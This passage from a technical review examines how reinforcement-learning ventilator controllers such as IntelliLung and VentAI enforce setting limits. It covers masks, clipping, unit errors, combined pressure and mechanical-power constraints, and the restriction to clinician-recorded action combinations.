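The paper's table lists the extra entries under driving pressure and PEEP. The entry under PEEP almost certainly belongs under tidal volume, because the table as printed would give 28,224 actions and PEEP is used in both modes.

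Most of the 26,880 actions combine incompatible settings, such as volume control with tidal volume "not used". Volume control has 7 × 9 × 6 × 4 = 1,512 consistent actions and pressure control has 7 × 7 × 6 × 4 = 1,176, for a total of 2,688, or a tenth of all actions.

A mask removes unwanted actions, commonly by setting the estimated value of each forbidden action to minus infinity so that it can never be the highest. IntelliLung's discrete controller gets the same effect by choosing only from a stored list of permitted combinations, which the team cut to the 1,870 found in the records. The network gives each bin a value, making 37 values in all if the "not used" bins are included. For each combination on the list, the program adds up the six values that apply, then picks the combination with the highest total.

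Masks don't have the edge problem of tanh, because the top bin is as easy to choose as a middle one. But the mask has to apply during training as well as at the bedside. Suppose that in some state the best permitted action has an estimated value of 0.6 and a forbidden one has 0.9. If training ignores the mask, the program uses 0.9 in its target for the previous hour and learns to steer patients towards that state, even though the forbidden action won't be available there. IntelliLung's code avoids this by taking the maximum over the same list of permitted actions in training and at the bedside.

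When comparing algorithms, the team left out the "not used" bins and reported that this changed the number of actions but not the final performance. A controller without these bins always outputs both a tidal volume and a driving pressure, so other software has to discard the one that the mode doesn't use. If a screen showed both, the physician would see a setting that the ventilator can't apply in that mode.

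### Levels without an upper edge

Dividing a setting into bins limits it only if the outermost bins are closed. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) used language models to write reward functions for several intensive care tasks. Their ventilation controller has 18 actions, which combine three levels of tidal volume, three of oxygen and two of PEEP. The top level of tidal volume is "8 ml/kg or more", so breaths of 8.1 and 20 ml/kg are the same action, and no mask can allow one and block the other.

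An earlier controller, VentAI, has finer bins but the same gap. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) describes seven bins for each of three settings, for 343 possible actions.

| Controller | Highest tidal volume bin (ml/kg) | Highest PEEP bin (cmH2O) | Highest oxygen bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IntelliLung, 2025 (Yousuf and colleagues) | 11–12 | 20–50 | 80–100% |
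| VentAI (Peine and colleagues) | Above 15 | Above 15 | Above 55% |
| medR (Xu and colleagues) | 8 or more | Above 5 | 50% or more |

Of the open bins, only those for oxygen are harmless, since no gas contains more than 100% oxygen. Open bins can be avoided when working with recorded data. For a dialysis task in the same paper, Xu and colleagues clip the dose to between 0 and 60 ml/kg per hour.

Training kept VentAI away from the highest tidal volumes but not the lowest. In 36,225 test decisions, it never chose a tidal volume above 15 ml/kg, whereas clinicians had done so 131 times. But it chose the lowest bin, 0 to 2.5 ml/kg, 218 more times than the clinicians did, a difference of 0.6% of all decisions. For a man with a predicted weight of 70 kg, the top of that bin is 175 ml, of which about 150 ml would fill the airways, leaving only 25 ml for the air sacs. These choices may reflect odd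 entries in the records, but the action space allowed them.

Designers also can't count on controllers to favour small breaths. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, trained a controller on American records to choose between low, medium and high levels. It recommended the high level of tidal volume more often than physicians did, for both mildly and severely ill patients. They suggest that small breaths with high PEEP may not suit every ventilated patient, which is plausible. But the safety of a "high" recommendation depends on the number that someone eventually enters.

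### Turning a bin back into a number

A ventilator needs a PEEP of 6 or 7, not "4 to 8". Either the software converts the bin into a number by a fixed rule, or the physician picks a value from it. Yousuf and colleagues tested what the conversion does, using a measure that they call policy coverage:

$$d^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log p_{\theta}(s, \pi(s))\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded data, $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy chooses in state $s$, and $p_\theta$ is a model fitted to the recorded pairs of states and actions. The coverage score is the average log-likelihood of the policy's choices under that model. A higher score means the choices are closer to recorded practice. The score can be above zero because the likelihood of a continuous quantity is a density, which can exceed 1.

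The score shows differences that comparing overall distributions would miss, because a controller can use large and small breaths as often as clinicians do but give them to different patients. The overall spread of tidal volumes looked similar for clinicians and the trained policies, but on tidal volume alone, HybridIQL scored −11.77 and HybridEDAC −167.77.

The team ran the conversion test on HybridIQL, which had the best coverage among their controllers. They sorted each of its choices into the clinicians' bins, then converted the bins back into numbers in four ways.

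| Conversion | Coverage score |
| --- | --- |
| None (original output) | −0.38 |
| Most common recorded value in the bin (the mode) | −35.99 |
| Random draw from a bell curve around the mode | −262.21 |
| Mean of the bin | −618.84 |
| Random draw, all values in the bin equally likely | −2452.91 |

Even the best conversion moved the policy about as far from recorded practice as HybridEDAC was, and HybridEDAC had the worst coverage of the three trained controllers, at −38.13. Converting each bin to its mode probably works best because clinicians favour particular values. If most patients in the lowest oxygen bin get 30% or 35%, the mean might be 32.4%, which hardly any clinician sets. Any fixed rule also gives the same number to every patient in a bin, even where the original policy distinguished between them.

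The scores rank the conversions, but the gaps between them don't measure danger to patients. Under a normal distribution, the log-likelihood falls by half the square of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. If the model expects a certain tidal volume with a standard deviation of 0.05 ml/kg, a difference of 0.5 ml/kg is ten standard deviations and lowers the log-likelihood by 50, though few clinicians would worry about a difference that small.

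They also depend heavily on the fitted model. An unofficial summary of the conference version by Yousuf and colleagues gives −0.62 for the mode and −1.26 for uniform sampling, with coverage measured by a different model. The order is the same, but the gap is less than one point instead of over 2,400.

It is unknown whether patients would fare worse. The team tried to estimate the value of the converted policies from the records, but for every conversion except the mode, the estimates were either far too high or did not converge. Uniform sampling was meant to represent the choices a clinician might make within a bin. This is pessimistic, since a real clinician would check the patient's oxygen and acidity first. But the team warns that showing clinicians a bin can nudge them towards a poor value inside it.

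Converting a bin to a number can also produce a setting outside the limit. A uniform draw from the 2025 PEEP bin of 20 to 50 cmH2O averages 35, although the published ceiling is 20. The last range check therefore has to come after the conversion, on the number sent to the screen or the ventilator.

### Inside the policy, after it or in the ventilator

A limit applied during training, such as tanh or a mask, is part of the policy. The Q-values then refer to actions the controller can take, and the controller tested is the one clinicians will use.

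Adding a clip to a finished controller is quicker and keeps the settings in range just as reliably, but it makes the controller carry out actions its policy never selected. Suppose the estimated value for a patient is 0.7 at a tidal volume of 8 ml/kg, 0.5 at 12 and 0.8 at 14. The policy selects 14. The clip lowers this to 12, which has the lowest estimated value of the three, even though 8 was also within the permitted range.

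A mask added after training would at least have chosen the 8, because the program chooses again among the permitted actions. Training with the mask is still better, because Q-values learned without it are calculated as if the controller could use forbidden settings in later hours, and so they overestimate some present choices.

Clipping one setting can also spoil a combination of settings that were chosen together. For a patient in pressure control with a compliance of 20 ml/cmH2O, a policy might select a driving pressure of 30 cmH2O at 12 breaths a minute, which gives 600 ml per breath and 7.2 litres per minute. Clipping the pressure to 26 cmH2O while the rate stays at 12 reduces these to 520 ml and 6.2 litres. A policy trained under the same ceiling could have learned to raise the rate to 14, which would give 7.3 litres per minute.

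How much this matters depends on how often the clip changes an action, which developers can count on test records. If it changes one action in ten thousand, retraining may not be worth the effort. If it changes one in ten, the controller in use differs substantially from the one they trained, and they need to recalculate its coverage and estimated performance with the clip in place. Den Hengst's guideline filter avoids the mismatch because it applies both during training and when the controller chooses actions. A filter can also take the patient's state into account, which a fixed clip does not.

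The third place for a limit is the ventilator. A ceiling there still works if the controller's software fails or a message is garbled on the way, and it applies in the machine's units, millilitres and cmH2O. Unless it adjusts to the patient, though, it has to be loose enough for the largest adult. In an advisory system, it does not change what the physician sees on the screen. In a closed loop, the controller must read back the setting that the ventilator adopted. Otherwise, if the controller requests a driving pressure of 30 cmH2O and the ventilator caps it at 26, the controller will treat the patient's response to 26 as a response to 30.

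Limits are useful in all three places because each serves a different purpose. Limits in training shape what the controller learns, a check on the final number catches mistakes in conversion and rounding, and the ventilator's ceiling guards against failures in any earlier step.

### Limits in the wrong unit

All of these methods compare a setting with a lower and an upper limit, which works only if the setting and both limits are defined the same way. Tidal volume is the riskiest case because "ml/kg" doesn't specify which weight to use. Peine et al. and Xu et al. state that they use ideal weight, which here means predicted weight. The table of ranges in Yousuf et al. gives only "ml/kg", and their controller receives both height and actual weight as inputs.

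Consider a woman who is 155 cm tall and weighs 110 kg. Her predicted weight is 45.5 + 0.91 × (155 − 152.4) = 47.9 kg. Suppose that a programmer multiplies by her actual weight instead:

| Controller's choice | Correct volume | Volume with actual weight | What she actually receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 ml/kg (lower limit) | 144 ml | 330 ml | 6.9 ml/kg of predicted weight |
| 6 ml/kg | 287 ml | 660 ml | 13.8 ml/kg |
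| 12 ml/kg (upper limit) | 574 ml | 1,320 ml | 27.6 ml/kg |

If the controller chooses 6 ml/kg, the standard protective volume, she gets a breath above the intended ceiling. The range check accepts the setting because 6 is between 3 and 12. The lower limit also prevents the controller from giving her 6 ml/kg of predicted weight, because the smallest breath it can choose is 6.9 ml/kg.

A fixed ceiling of 800 ml in the ventilator would stop the 1,320 ml breath but allow the 660 ml one. A better safeguard is a separate program that calculates her predicted weight from height and sex, then checks that the final volume in millilitres is between 3 and 12 times that weight. It would reject 660 ml because her maximum is 574 ml. It would not catch a wrong height in the record, since both calculations would use that height.

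The mistake has different effects if the team also used actual weight to prepare the training records. A recorded breath of 383 ml, which is 8 ml/kg of her predicted weight, would then appear as 3.5 ml/kg. The controller would learn and recommend on the same wrong scale, so its typical volumes in millilitres might look reasonable, and testers who examined only typical cases could miss the error. The limits would still be wrong. A breath of 6 ml/kg of predicted weight would appear as 2.6 ml/kg and fall below the lower limit.

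A pressure setting can be misread in a similar way. If the controller sends a driving pressure of 14 cmH2O to a ventilator that reads the setting as total pressure, and PEEP is 10 cmH2O, the patient gets a driving pressure of only 4 cmH2O. At a compliance of 50 ml/cmH2O, the breath shrinks from 700 to 200 ml. Both driving pressures are within IntelliLung's range.

Clipping can hide a unit error in the oxygen setting. Some software stores 60% oxygen as 0.60 and some as 60. If a value of 0.60 reaches a clip with limits of 21% and 100%, the clip raises it to 21%. A patient who needs 60% oxygen then gets ordinary air, and the setting on the screen looks valid. A controller trained within its range should never produce a number that far outside it, so it is safer to reject the value, keep the current setting and alert the staff.

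## Why settings that are each in range can be unsafe together

Even if the software enforces every range correctly and in the right unit, the controller can choose an unsafe combination, because the lungs respond to all the settings at once. Settings that clinicians accept individually can together produce a pressure or volume that no clinician would accept.

### The corners of the permitted ranges

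The man in the earlier examples has a predicted weight of 70 kg, so IntelliLung's range of 3 to 12 ml/kg allows him breaths of 210 to 840 ml. The table combines settings from the ends of their permitted ranges.

| Mode | Settings | Compliance (ml/cmH2O) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure control | PEEP 20, driving pressure 26 | Any | Plateau pressure of 46 cmH2O |
| Pressure control | Driving pressure 26 | 50 | Breaths of 1,300 ml (18.6 ml/kg) |
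| Volume control | 12 ml/kg, PEEP 20 | 20 | Driving pressure of 42, plateau pressure of 62 cmH2O |
| Volume control | 12 ml/kg, rate 60 | Any | 50.4 litres per minute |
| Volume control | 3 ml/kg, rate 5 | Any | 1.05 litres per minute |

A plateau pressure of 46 cmH2O is about one and a half times the usual limit of 30. In pressure control, the air sacs reach the full 46 only if inflation lasts long enough for the flow to stop (Chiumello, Coppola and colleagues, 2025, *Bedside ventilatory settings guided by respiratory mechanics in acute respiratory distress syndrome*). Inflation often lasts that long at ordinary breathing rates.

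The 50.4 litres per minute is at least five times the usual target of 8–10. It would remove so much carbon dioxide that the blood would become alkaline and the arteries to the brain would narrow. Many ventilators couldn't deliver it. If inflation takes a third of each one-second cycle, 840 ml must enter at about 2.5 litres per second. Chiumello and colleagues put airway resistance in intubated adults at 5–10 cmH2O per litre per second, so the flow alone would add 13–25 cmH2O to the peak pressure. The ranges allow such breaths, though the ventilator's own pressure alarm would probably cut them short.

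The opposite corner is dangerous because most of the gas never reaches the air sacs. About 150 ml of each 210 ml breath fills the airways, which leaves 60 ml, or 0.3 litres per minute. Gas leaving healthy air sacs contains 5–6% carbon dioxide, so this removes about 17 ml of carbon dioxide a minute, while an adult produces roughly 200 ml. Diseased lungs remove even less. In Coppola, Caccioppola and colleagues (2019), *Dynamic hyperinflation and intrinsic positive end-expiratory pressure in ARDS patients*, about a fifth of each breath went to air sacs with too little blood flow to use it. If the same were true of this patient, he would lose another 42 of his 60 ml.

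Combinations far from the corners can also exceed the limits. A PEEP of 14 with a driving pressure of 18 gives a plateau pressure of 32 cmH2O, though both settings are well inside their ranges. The patients in *Extracorporeal Multiorgan Support During Prone Positioning in Severe ARDS* started with a median PEEP of 12 and a median driving pressure of 20, which also add up to 32.

### Each mode leaves one limit idle

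IntelliLung has upper limits on both tidal volume and driving pressure, but each mode uses only one of them because the other quantity is not a setting in that mode. Volume control can therefore produce a driving pressure of 42 cmH2O, and pressure control can deliver a tidal volume of 18.6 ml/kg. Chiumello and colleagues give 50–80 ml/cmH2O as the typical compliance for intubated patients. At 80 ml/cmH2O, a driving pressure of 26 cmH2O would deliver 2,080 ml, or almost 30 ml/kg, although a real lung stiffens as it fills and would probably take less.

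The lower limits can also allow unsafe ventilation. In pressure control, a driving pressure of 6 cmH2O at a compliance of 20 ml/cmH2O delivers 120 ml, which is too little to fill the airways. The minimum tidal volume of 3 ml/kg does not prevent this.

For this patient, the two ceilings allow the same largest breath only at a compliance of 840 / 26, or about 32 ml/cmH2O. Volume control can exceed the pressure ceiling if his lungs are stiffer than that, and pressure control can exceed the volume ceiling if they are more compliant. In the severe ARDS patients just mentioned, the median compliance was 28 and the middle half ranged from 21 to 39, so some would be at risk in volume control and others in pressure control.

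The controller also chooses the mode, so it can avoid the limit that applies in one mode by switching to another. At a compliance of 20, the largest breath it can give is 26 × 20 = 520 ml in pressure control, but 840 ml in volume control. The ranges don't prevent this switch, because comparing the two limits requires knowing the patient's compliance.

### A rectangle cut by a slanted line

The general problem is easiest to see on a graph with PEEP on one axis and driving pressure on the other. Separate ranges of 0–20 and 0–26 form a rectangle with an area of 520. The limit on plateau pressure is a coupled constraint, meaning a limit on a quantity that depends on several settings:

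$$\text{PEEP} + \text{driving pressure} \le 30$$

The boundary of this constraint is a slanted line that cuts off the upper corner of the rectangle, from a PEEP of 4 with a driving pressure of 26 to a PEEP of 20 with a driving pressure of 10. The triangle beyond it has two sides of 16 and an area of 128, about 25% of the rectangle. If only whole-number settings are counted, PEEP and driving pressure add up to more than 30 in 136 of 567 combinations, or 24%.

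A designer could lower both ceilings until the whole rectangle fits under the line, but this also removes acceptable combinations.

| PEEP ceiling | Driving pressure ceiling | Share of acceptable area kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 15 | 57% |
| 10 | 20 | 51% |
| 4 | 26 | 27% |

The best pair of separate ranges caps PEEP and driving pressure at 15 each, which keeps 225 of the acceptable area of 392. It rules out a PEEP of 18 with a driving pressure of 10, which might suit a patient whose lungs collapse at lower PEEP. It also rules out a PEEP of 5 with a driving pressure of 20, which a patient with severe acidosis might need. These combinations give plateau pressures of only 28 and 25. But separate ranges that allow both must also allow a PEEP of 18 with a driving pressure of 20, which gives a plateau pressure of 38.

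The 25% is a share of the graph, not the probability of an unsafe choice. Clinicians rarely choose values near the upper corner. *The Association Between Mechanical Power Within the First 24 Hours* (von Düring, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a median PEEP of 8 cmH2O in a Toronto registry of 9,031 patients with low blood oxygen. The median plateau pressure was 19 cmH2O, although staff had recorded it for only 12% of the patients.

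In volume control, the line between safe and unsafe settings depends on the patient's lung compliance. The axes are now PEEP and tidal volume, and the constraint is PEEP + tidal volume / compliance ≤ 30. For the 70 kg man, about 9% of the permitted rectangle is above the limit at a compliance of 50, and about 70% at a compliance of 20. A rectangle small enough to protect him when his lungs are stiff would exclude many harmless settings once he recovered.

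Some unsafe combinations involve the patient's condition as well as the settings. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VentAgent*, built a ventilation controller from language models and tested it on simulated ARDS patients. Their scoring applies a fixed penalty when high PEEP occurs with low blood pressure, whatever the other pressures are, because the combination can lead to circulatory collapse. The same PEEP may be harmless when blood pressure is normal.

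Their results also show how little limits on settings can guarantee. All six settings in their simulator had limits. Yet when the researchers prompted a language model to choose settings for severe cases, it broke the acidity limit (a pH below 7.15) 28–37% of the time, depending on the style of prompt. Driving pressure, which results from the settings in the volume control mode they used, exceeded 15 cmH2O at a rate of 12.75% in these simpler controllers. VentAgent, which has separate components generate arguments for lung protection, oxygen and acidity, reduced the acidity violations to 8%. The language model, GPT-4o mini, is small and old and had not learned from treatment records, so these rates don't predict how often a controller like IntelliLung would break these limits.

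### Mechanical power

Plateau pressure ignores how often the lung is stretched. Mechanical power, the energy that the ventilator transfers to the lungs and chest wall each minute, takes this into account. Gattinoni and colleagues proposed in 2016 that it contributes to lung injury, and *Accuracy of calculating mechanical power of ventilation by one commonly used equation* gives their formula. Chiumello and colleagues list simplified versions for the two modes:

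$$\text{Volume control: } MP = 0.098 \times RR \times V_T \times \left(P_{peak} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta P\right)$$

$$\text{Pressure control: } MP = 0.098 \times RR \times V_T \times (PEEP + \Delta P)$$

Here $RR$ is respiratory rate, $V_T$ is tidal volume in litres, $\Delta P$ is driving pressure and $P_{peak}$ is the highest airway pressure during the breath. Pressure times volume is energy, which the factor 0.098 converts to joules, so the result is in joules per minute (J/min).

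If the 70 kg man is in pressure control with a compliance of 30 ml/cmH2O and a driving pressure of 14 cmH2O, each breath is 420 ml, the standard 6 ml/kg.

| Rate | PEEP (cmH2O) | Plateau pressure (cmH2O) | Minute ventilation (litres) | Mechanical power (J/min) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5 | 19 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 26 | 6.7 | 17.1 |
| 28 | 5 | 19 | 11.8 | 21.9 |
| 28 | 12 | 26 | 11.8 | 30.0 |

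All four rows meet the usual targets for tidal volume, driving pressure and plateau pressure, but the power in the last row is well over twice that in the first. Raising PEEP alone adds 4.6 J/min, and raising the rate alone adds 9.4. Raising both adds 17.5, more than the sum, because the formula multiplies them. In volume control, with the rate (60), tidal volume (12 ml/kg) and PEEP (20) all at their upper limits, a compliance of 50 and a resistance of 10, the power would be about 265 J/min.

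Whether any particular figure should be a limit is much less clear. The proposed thresholds have come from different groups of patients and different kinds of analysis:

- 12 J/min, at which ventilation injured healthy pigs. *Effect of driving pressure on mortality in ARDS patients* then found different survival above and below this value in data from two ARDS trials.
- 17 J/min, which an earlier study linked to higher mortality and longer hospital stays.
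- 18.7 J/min, the best dividing line for 28-day mortality among 1,333 ARDS patients in *Exploring the association of mechanical power with mortality and phenotypes*.
- 22 J/min, which another study linked to higher mortality at 28 days and three years.

Von Düring and colleagues looked for a safe threshold for mechanical power. Patients above 17 J/min had 58% higher odds of dying in intensive care (95% confidence interval 44% to 72%), after adjustment for how sick they were. They estimated the point where risk changed at 7.2 J/min with one method (confidence interval 6.2 to 29.4) and 18.4 J/min with another, and concluded that risk rises continuously. The study did not assign patients to a level of power, so unmeasured differences in illness could explain some of the association.

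Their data do show why a limit on tidal volume can't replace a limit on power. Median tidal volume was almost the same in the low-power and high-power groups (6.7 and 6.6 ml/kg), but median power was 10 J/min in the first and 22 J/min in the second. The high-power group had a higher respiratory rate (28 vs. 20 breaths/min) and a higher PEEP (10 vs. 5 cmH2O).

A hard limit of 17 J/min would also be difficult to defend. The severe ARDS patients receiving extracorporeal support started at a median of 28.5 J/min and were still at 27.4 at the last measurement. In *Bedside Assessment of PEEP-Induced Volume and Mechanical Power in Mechanically Ventilated Adults*, some patients without ARDS exceeded both 17 J/min and a plateau pressure of 30 at a PEEP of only about 8. Lowering power often means ventilating less, which makes the blood more acidic. In one of the simulated cases from Hao and colleagues,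 VentAgent kept power near 15.5 J/min, but the patient's pH took 11 hours to rise above 7.25. Power is therefore more useful for comparing combinations of settings that meet the patient's needs than as a fixed ceiling.

Chiumello and colleagues also describe a simpler index, four times the driving pressure plus the respiratory rate, which predicts outcomes in ARDS about as well as the full formula. Raising the rate from 16 to 28 raises this index as much as adding 3 cmH2O of driving pressure. The index leaves out PEEP, so the first two rows of the table have the same score.

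### Gas trapped at high rates

A high rate also leaves less time to breathe out. How much time a patient needs depends on the time constant, which is airway resistance multiplied by compliance. *Expiratory time constants in mechanically ventilated patients* gives a normal range of 0.5–0.8 seconds for patients on a ventilator. The time constant is shorter in stiff ARDS lungs and longer in asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). *Respiratory pyramid interface (RPI)* uses the standard model of exponential emptying, in which a patient has exhaled 63% of a breath after one time constant, 86% after two and 95% after three.

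If the next breath starts too early, some gas stays behind. Each breath adds to it until the higher pressure in the lungs pushes out as much gas as comes in. With an expiratory time $t_E$ and a time constant $\tau$, the trapped volume settles at

$$V_{trapped} = V_T \times \frac{e^{-t_E/\tau}}{1 - e^{-t_E/\tau}}$$

Dividing this volume by compliance gives intrinsic PEEP, the pressure left in the lungs above the PEEP the clinician set. The next table assumes 420 ml breaths in volume control, a compliance of 50, and two thirds of each cycle for breathing out.

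| Rate | Time to breathe out (seconds) | Intrinsic PEEP, time constant 0.6 s | Intrinsic PEEP, time constant 1.2 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 2.67 | 0.1 cmH2O | 1.0 cmH2O |
| 30 | 1.33 | 1.0 cmH2O | 4.1 cmH2O |
| 60 | 0.67 | 4.1 cmH2O | 11.3 cmH2O |

At 12 ml/kg, all of these pressures double. At a rate of 60 and a time constant of 1.2 seconds, the patient would have an intrinsic PEEP of almost 23 cmH2O, more than IntelliLung's ceiling of 20 for the PEEP setting.

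Measurements at ordinary rates fit the low figures in the first row. Coppola and colleagues found intrinsic PEEP in 87 of 217 ARDS patients, with a median of only 1.1 cmH2O. Those patients had a median rate of 18 breaths a minute, compared with 15 in the others. The study excluded people with asthma or COPD and tested no rates near 60 breaths a minute, so it is reassuring about normal practice but not about the permitted maximum. The formula may overstate the problem somewhat, because postoperative patients in *Six methods to determine expiratory time constants in mechanically ventilated patients* needed only 2.2 time constants, not 3, to exhale 95% of a breath.

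IntelliLung's six settings don't include inspiratory time, so the controller can set the breathing rate without controlling how much of each cycle is left for exhaling. At 30 breaths per minute, each cycle lasts two seconds. That leaves 1.33 seconds to exhale if inflation is set to take a third of the cycle, but only one second if it is set to take half.

In volume control, trapped gas raises the plateau pressure. In pressure control, the peak pressure is fixed, so trapped gas reduces the driving pressure and the breaths get smaller. A controller that raises the rate when carbon dioxide rises may then get less ventilation than expected and raise the rate again. Trapped gas also makes the driving pressure look too high if only the set PEEP is subtracted from plateau pressure, so *Bedside Assessment of the Respiratory System During Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* advises including intrinsic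 PEEP in the calculation.

### How a policy could reach a corner

IntelliLung's ranges permit the corner settings above. Yousuf and colleagues do not report that their controllers recommended any of them, and a well-trained policy would be unlikely to do so for most patients. But several features of the training could make such recommendations more likely.

One reason is that the reward can favor unsafe combinations. Of the 12 points of weight in the safe-range reward, 10 are for blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity, and only 1 is for blood pressure. None is for plateau pressure, tidal volume or mechanical power. Suppose a patient has low oxygen, high carbon dioxide and acidic blood. High PEEP may correct the oxygen, and high driving pressure may correct the carbon dioxide and acidity, which would raise the reward by up to 10/12 of a point an hour. If the pressure in the chest then lowers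 the patient's blood pressure, the reward would fall by only 1/12 of a point. Lung injury would affect the reward only later, through more days on the ventilator or an earlier death. The program would have to detect that effect in records where the sickest patients tended to get the highest pressures.

Adding pressure to the reward helps but may not be enough. Yu and colleagues' reward gives credit for lowering driving pressure. Even so, their method that overestimated values, which had no safeguard against unfamiliar actions, chose extreme settings on the digital twins, while their proposed method mostly chose moderate ones.

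Another weakness of IntelliLung's discrete controller is that it scores a combination by adding a separate value for each setting. A sum can't represent two settings that are good separately but bad together. Suppose that raising either PEEP or driving pressure alone improves a patient's true value from 0.5 to 0.7, but raising both lowers it to 0.1. If the records contain no cases with both raised, the controller learns a gain of 0.2 for each and estimates the combination at 0.9. The team's list of recorded combinations blocks this choice if no clinician ever made it.

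HybridIQL, which outputs numbers, can mix settings in another way, because it has a separate bell curve for each one. If half the clinicians treat a certain kind of patient with a PEEP of 18 cmH2O and a driving pressure of 12, and the other half use 8 and 22, every recorded plateau pressure (the sum of the two) is 30. Bell curves fitted to these records have means of 13 for PEEP and 17 for driving pressure, each with a standard deviation of 5. If the program draws each setting independently, about a quarter of its combinations have a plateau pressure above 35. If it uses the means instead, the plateau pressure stays at 30, but neither group chose that combination.

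The low corner could come from patients on extracorporeal lung support. In *Physiological and clinical effects of two ultraprotective ventilation strategies*, clinicians gave 69 such patients 5 breaths a minute at 1 ml/kg. IntelliLung's 26 state variables don't include whether a patient has this support. If its training records contain patients like these, with normal blood gases at a very low rate and volume, the program may learn that similar settings are safe for someone who depends on the ventilator alone.

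## Excluding combinations that clinicians never used

IntelliLung's discrete controller can choose only the 1,870 combinations of bins, out of 26,880, that occur at least once in the records. This restriction excludes some unsafe combinations without anyone having to list them.

### The case for the list

Yousuf and colleagues give a clinical reason and a statistical one for excluding combinations that clinicians never used. The clinical reason is that clinicians avoid dangerous combinations, so these should be missing from the records. Their example is a very low tidal volume together with a very low oxygen fraction, which could starve the organs of oxygen. The statistical reason is that a program may overrate a combination it has no data on, as described earlier, and excluding the combination prevents the program from choosing it.

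The statistical argument is sound, and *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the problem extrapolation error. Landers, Killian and colleagues (2024), in *BraVE*, also limit their program to recorded combinations. They expect this to work well in medicine, where doctors avoid prescribing certain drugs together. But they found that the restriction isn't enough by itself, because a standard Q-network that could choose only recorded actions failed to learn an effective policy on a navigation task.

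The cut from 26,880 combinations to 1,870 is also less protective than it sounds, because only 2,688 of the original combinations were consistent with a single ventilation mode. If the 1,870 all come from those 2,688, as the paper's description suggests, excluding combinations that clinicians never used removed 818 of the usable ones and kept 70%.

### What a single recorded hour allows

The clinical argument is weaker because the published code collects every distinct combination in the data, without counting how often each one occurs or checking how the patient did. A combination that appears in only one of the 1.25 million hours still goes on the list.

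Some of those hours will contain charting errors. The team removed implausible values, but plausible values can still form a wrong combination. Suppose staff raise a patient's PEEP from 8 to 16 cmH2O and lower the driving pressure from 20 to 12, which keeps the plateau pressure at 28. If they chart only the new PEEP, the team's method of filling gaps carries the old driving pressure forward. The record then shows a PEEP of 16 with a driving pressure of 20, which implies a plateau pressure of 36 that the patient never had.

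Other hours will be recorded correctly but show treatment given as a last resort. A patient dying of respiratory failure, for example, may get a PEEP of 18 and a driving pressure of 24. The bins for these settings are then available for every patient, including someone recovering from routine surgery.

The list of allowed combinations also gets longer as the data grow. If clinicians use a combination on average once in a million hours, independently from hour to hour, it has about a 71% chance of appearing in 1.25 million hours of data and is almost certain to appear in ten times as much. The IntelliLung team is collecting records from hospitals in Germany, Spain, Poland, Italy and the US, which should improve the value estimates but will probably also add dangerous combinations to the list.

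A combination that was safe for one patient can harm another. Suppose the records contain a tidal volume of 8 ml/kg with a PEEP of 12 cmH2O in volume control. For a man with a predicted weight of 70 kg and a compliance of 50 ml/cmH2O, this gives a plateau pressure of about 23 cmH2O. If his compliance were 20, the plateau pressure would be 40. The list of allowed combinations can't distinguish these cases because it contains only ventilator settings.

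The paper's example may have this problem. In volume control, 42 combinations pair the lowest tidal volume bin (3–4 ml/kg) with the lowest oxygen bin (21–40%), one for each choice of respiratory rate and PEEP. The list prevents the pairing only if none of the 42 appears in the records. That seems unlikely, because 21–40% is an ordinary oxygen setting, and patients on extracorporeal lung support often get very small breaths.

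Wide bins can allow settings that clinicians never used. If a clinician once used a PEEP of 16 with a driving pressure of 14, the list includes the combination of bins 16–20 and 14–18. The recorded plateau pressure was 30, but other values in those bins add up to almost 38. A single hour at 36 breaths a minute allows every rate in the bin from 35 to 60.

The list can also exclude good treatment. A combination may be missing because it is harmful, or because it is new, laborious or unfashionable. Besides the low rates of lung-protective ventilation mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues cite a study in which patients reached important oxygen saturation targets only 40% of the time. Practice like this is a poor guide to what is worth trying. If a future trial favours a combination that no hospital in the three databases used, the controller can't recommend it until someone changes the list.

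As mentioned earlier, Yousuf and colleagues concede that a controller may still propose unsafe actions found in the data. This is more accurate than their description of the restriction as eliminating unsafe combinations.

A designer could improve the list by requiring each combination to occur several times. Counting patients would be better than counting hours, because the average patient in these records contributes about 100 hours, so one unusual case could meet a 100-hour threshold alone. Requiring cases from more than one hospital would also filter out local habits and errors. Any such threshold removes more of the rare but legitimate treatments, so clinicians would have to review the deletions.

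Designers can remove some combinations without any data. In pressure control, 10 of the 42 pairs of PEEP and driving pressure bins have lower edges that add up to more than 30 cmH2O, so every setting in them exceeds the usual limit on plateau pressure. Deleting these pairs removes 280 of the 1,176 pressure-control combinations, including any that clinicians have used.

### Judging an action by the patient's state

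Most offline learning methods account for whether clinicians took an action for patients in a similar state, not just whether they ever took it. There are four common ways to do this.

**Batch-constrained Q-learning** first trains a model to predict what clinicians would do. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a version for controllers that choose from a list. It keeps an action only if

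$$\frac{G(a|s)}{\max_{\hat{a}} G(\hat{a}|s)} > \tau$$

where $G(a|s)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The program then picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. At $\tau = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning, and at $\tau = 1$ it is imitation.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3 and the most likely combination for a patient has a probability of 20%. The controller can then choose any combination with a probability above 6%. If clinicians disagree so much that the most likely combination has a probability of only 2%, the threshold falls to 0.6%. The rule is therefore loosest when clinicians disagree most, which is often when the patient is sickest.

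This method comes closest to a hard limit because it removes actions completely. But which actions it removes depends on a learned model that may be wrong about unusual patients, so nobody can list in advance what the controller will never do. The method also tends to stay close to its data. In tests on Atari games, it did better than the other offline methods, but Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as similar to robust imitation.

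**Conservative Q-learning** adds a penalty during training. For each recorded state, the version used in IntelliLung penalises

$$\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{data}})$$

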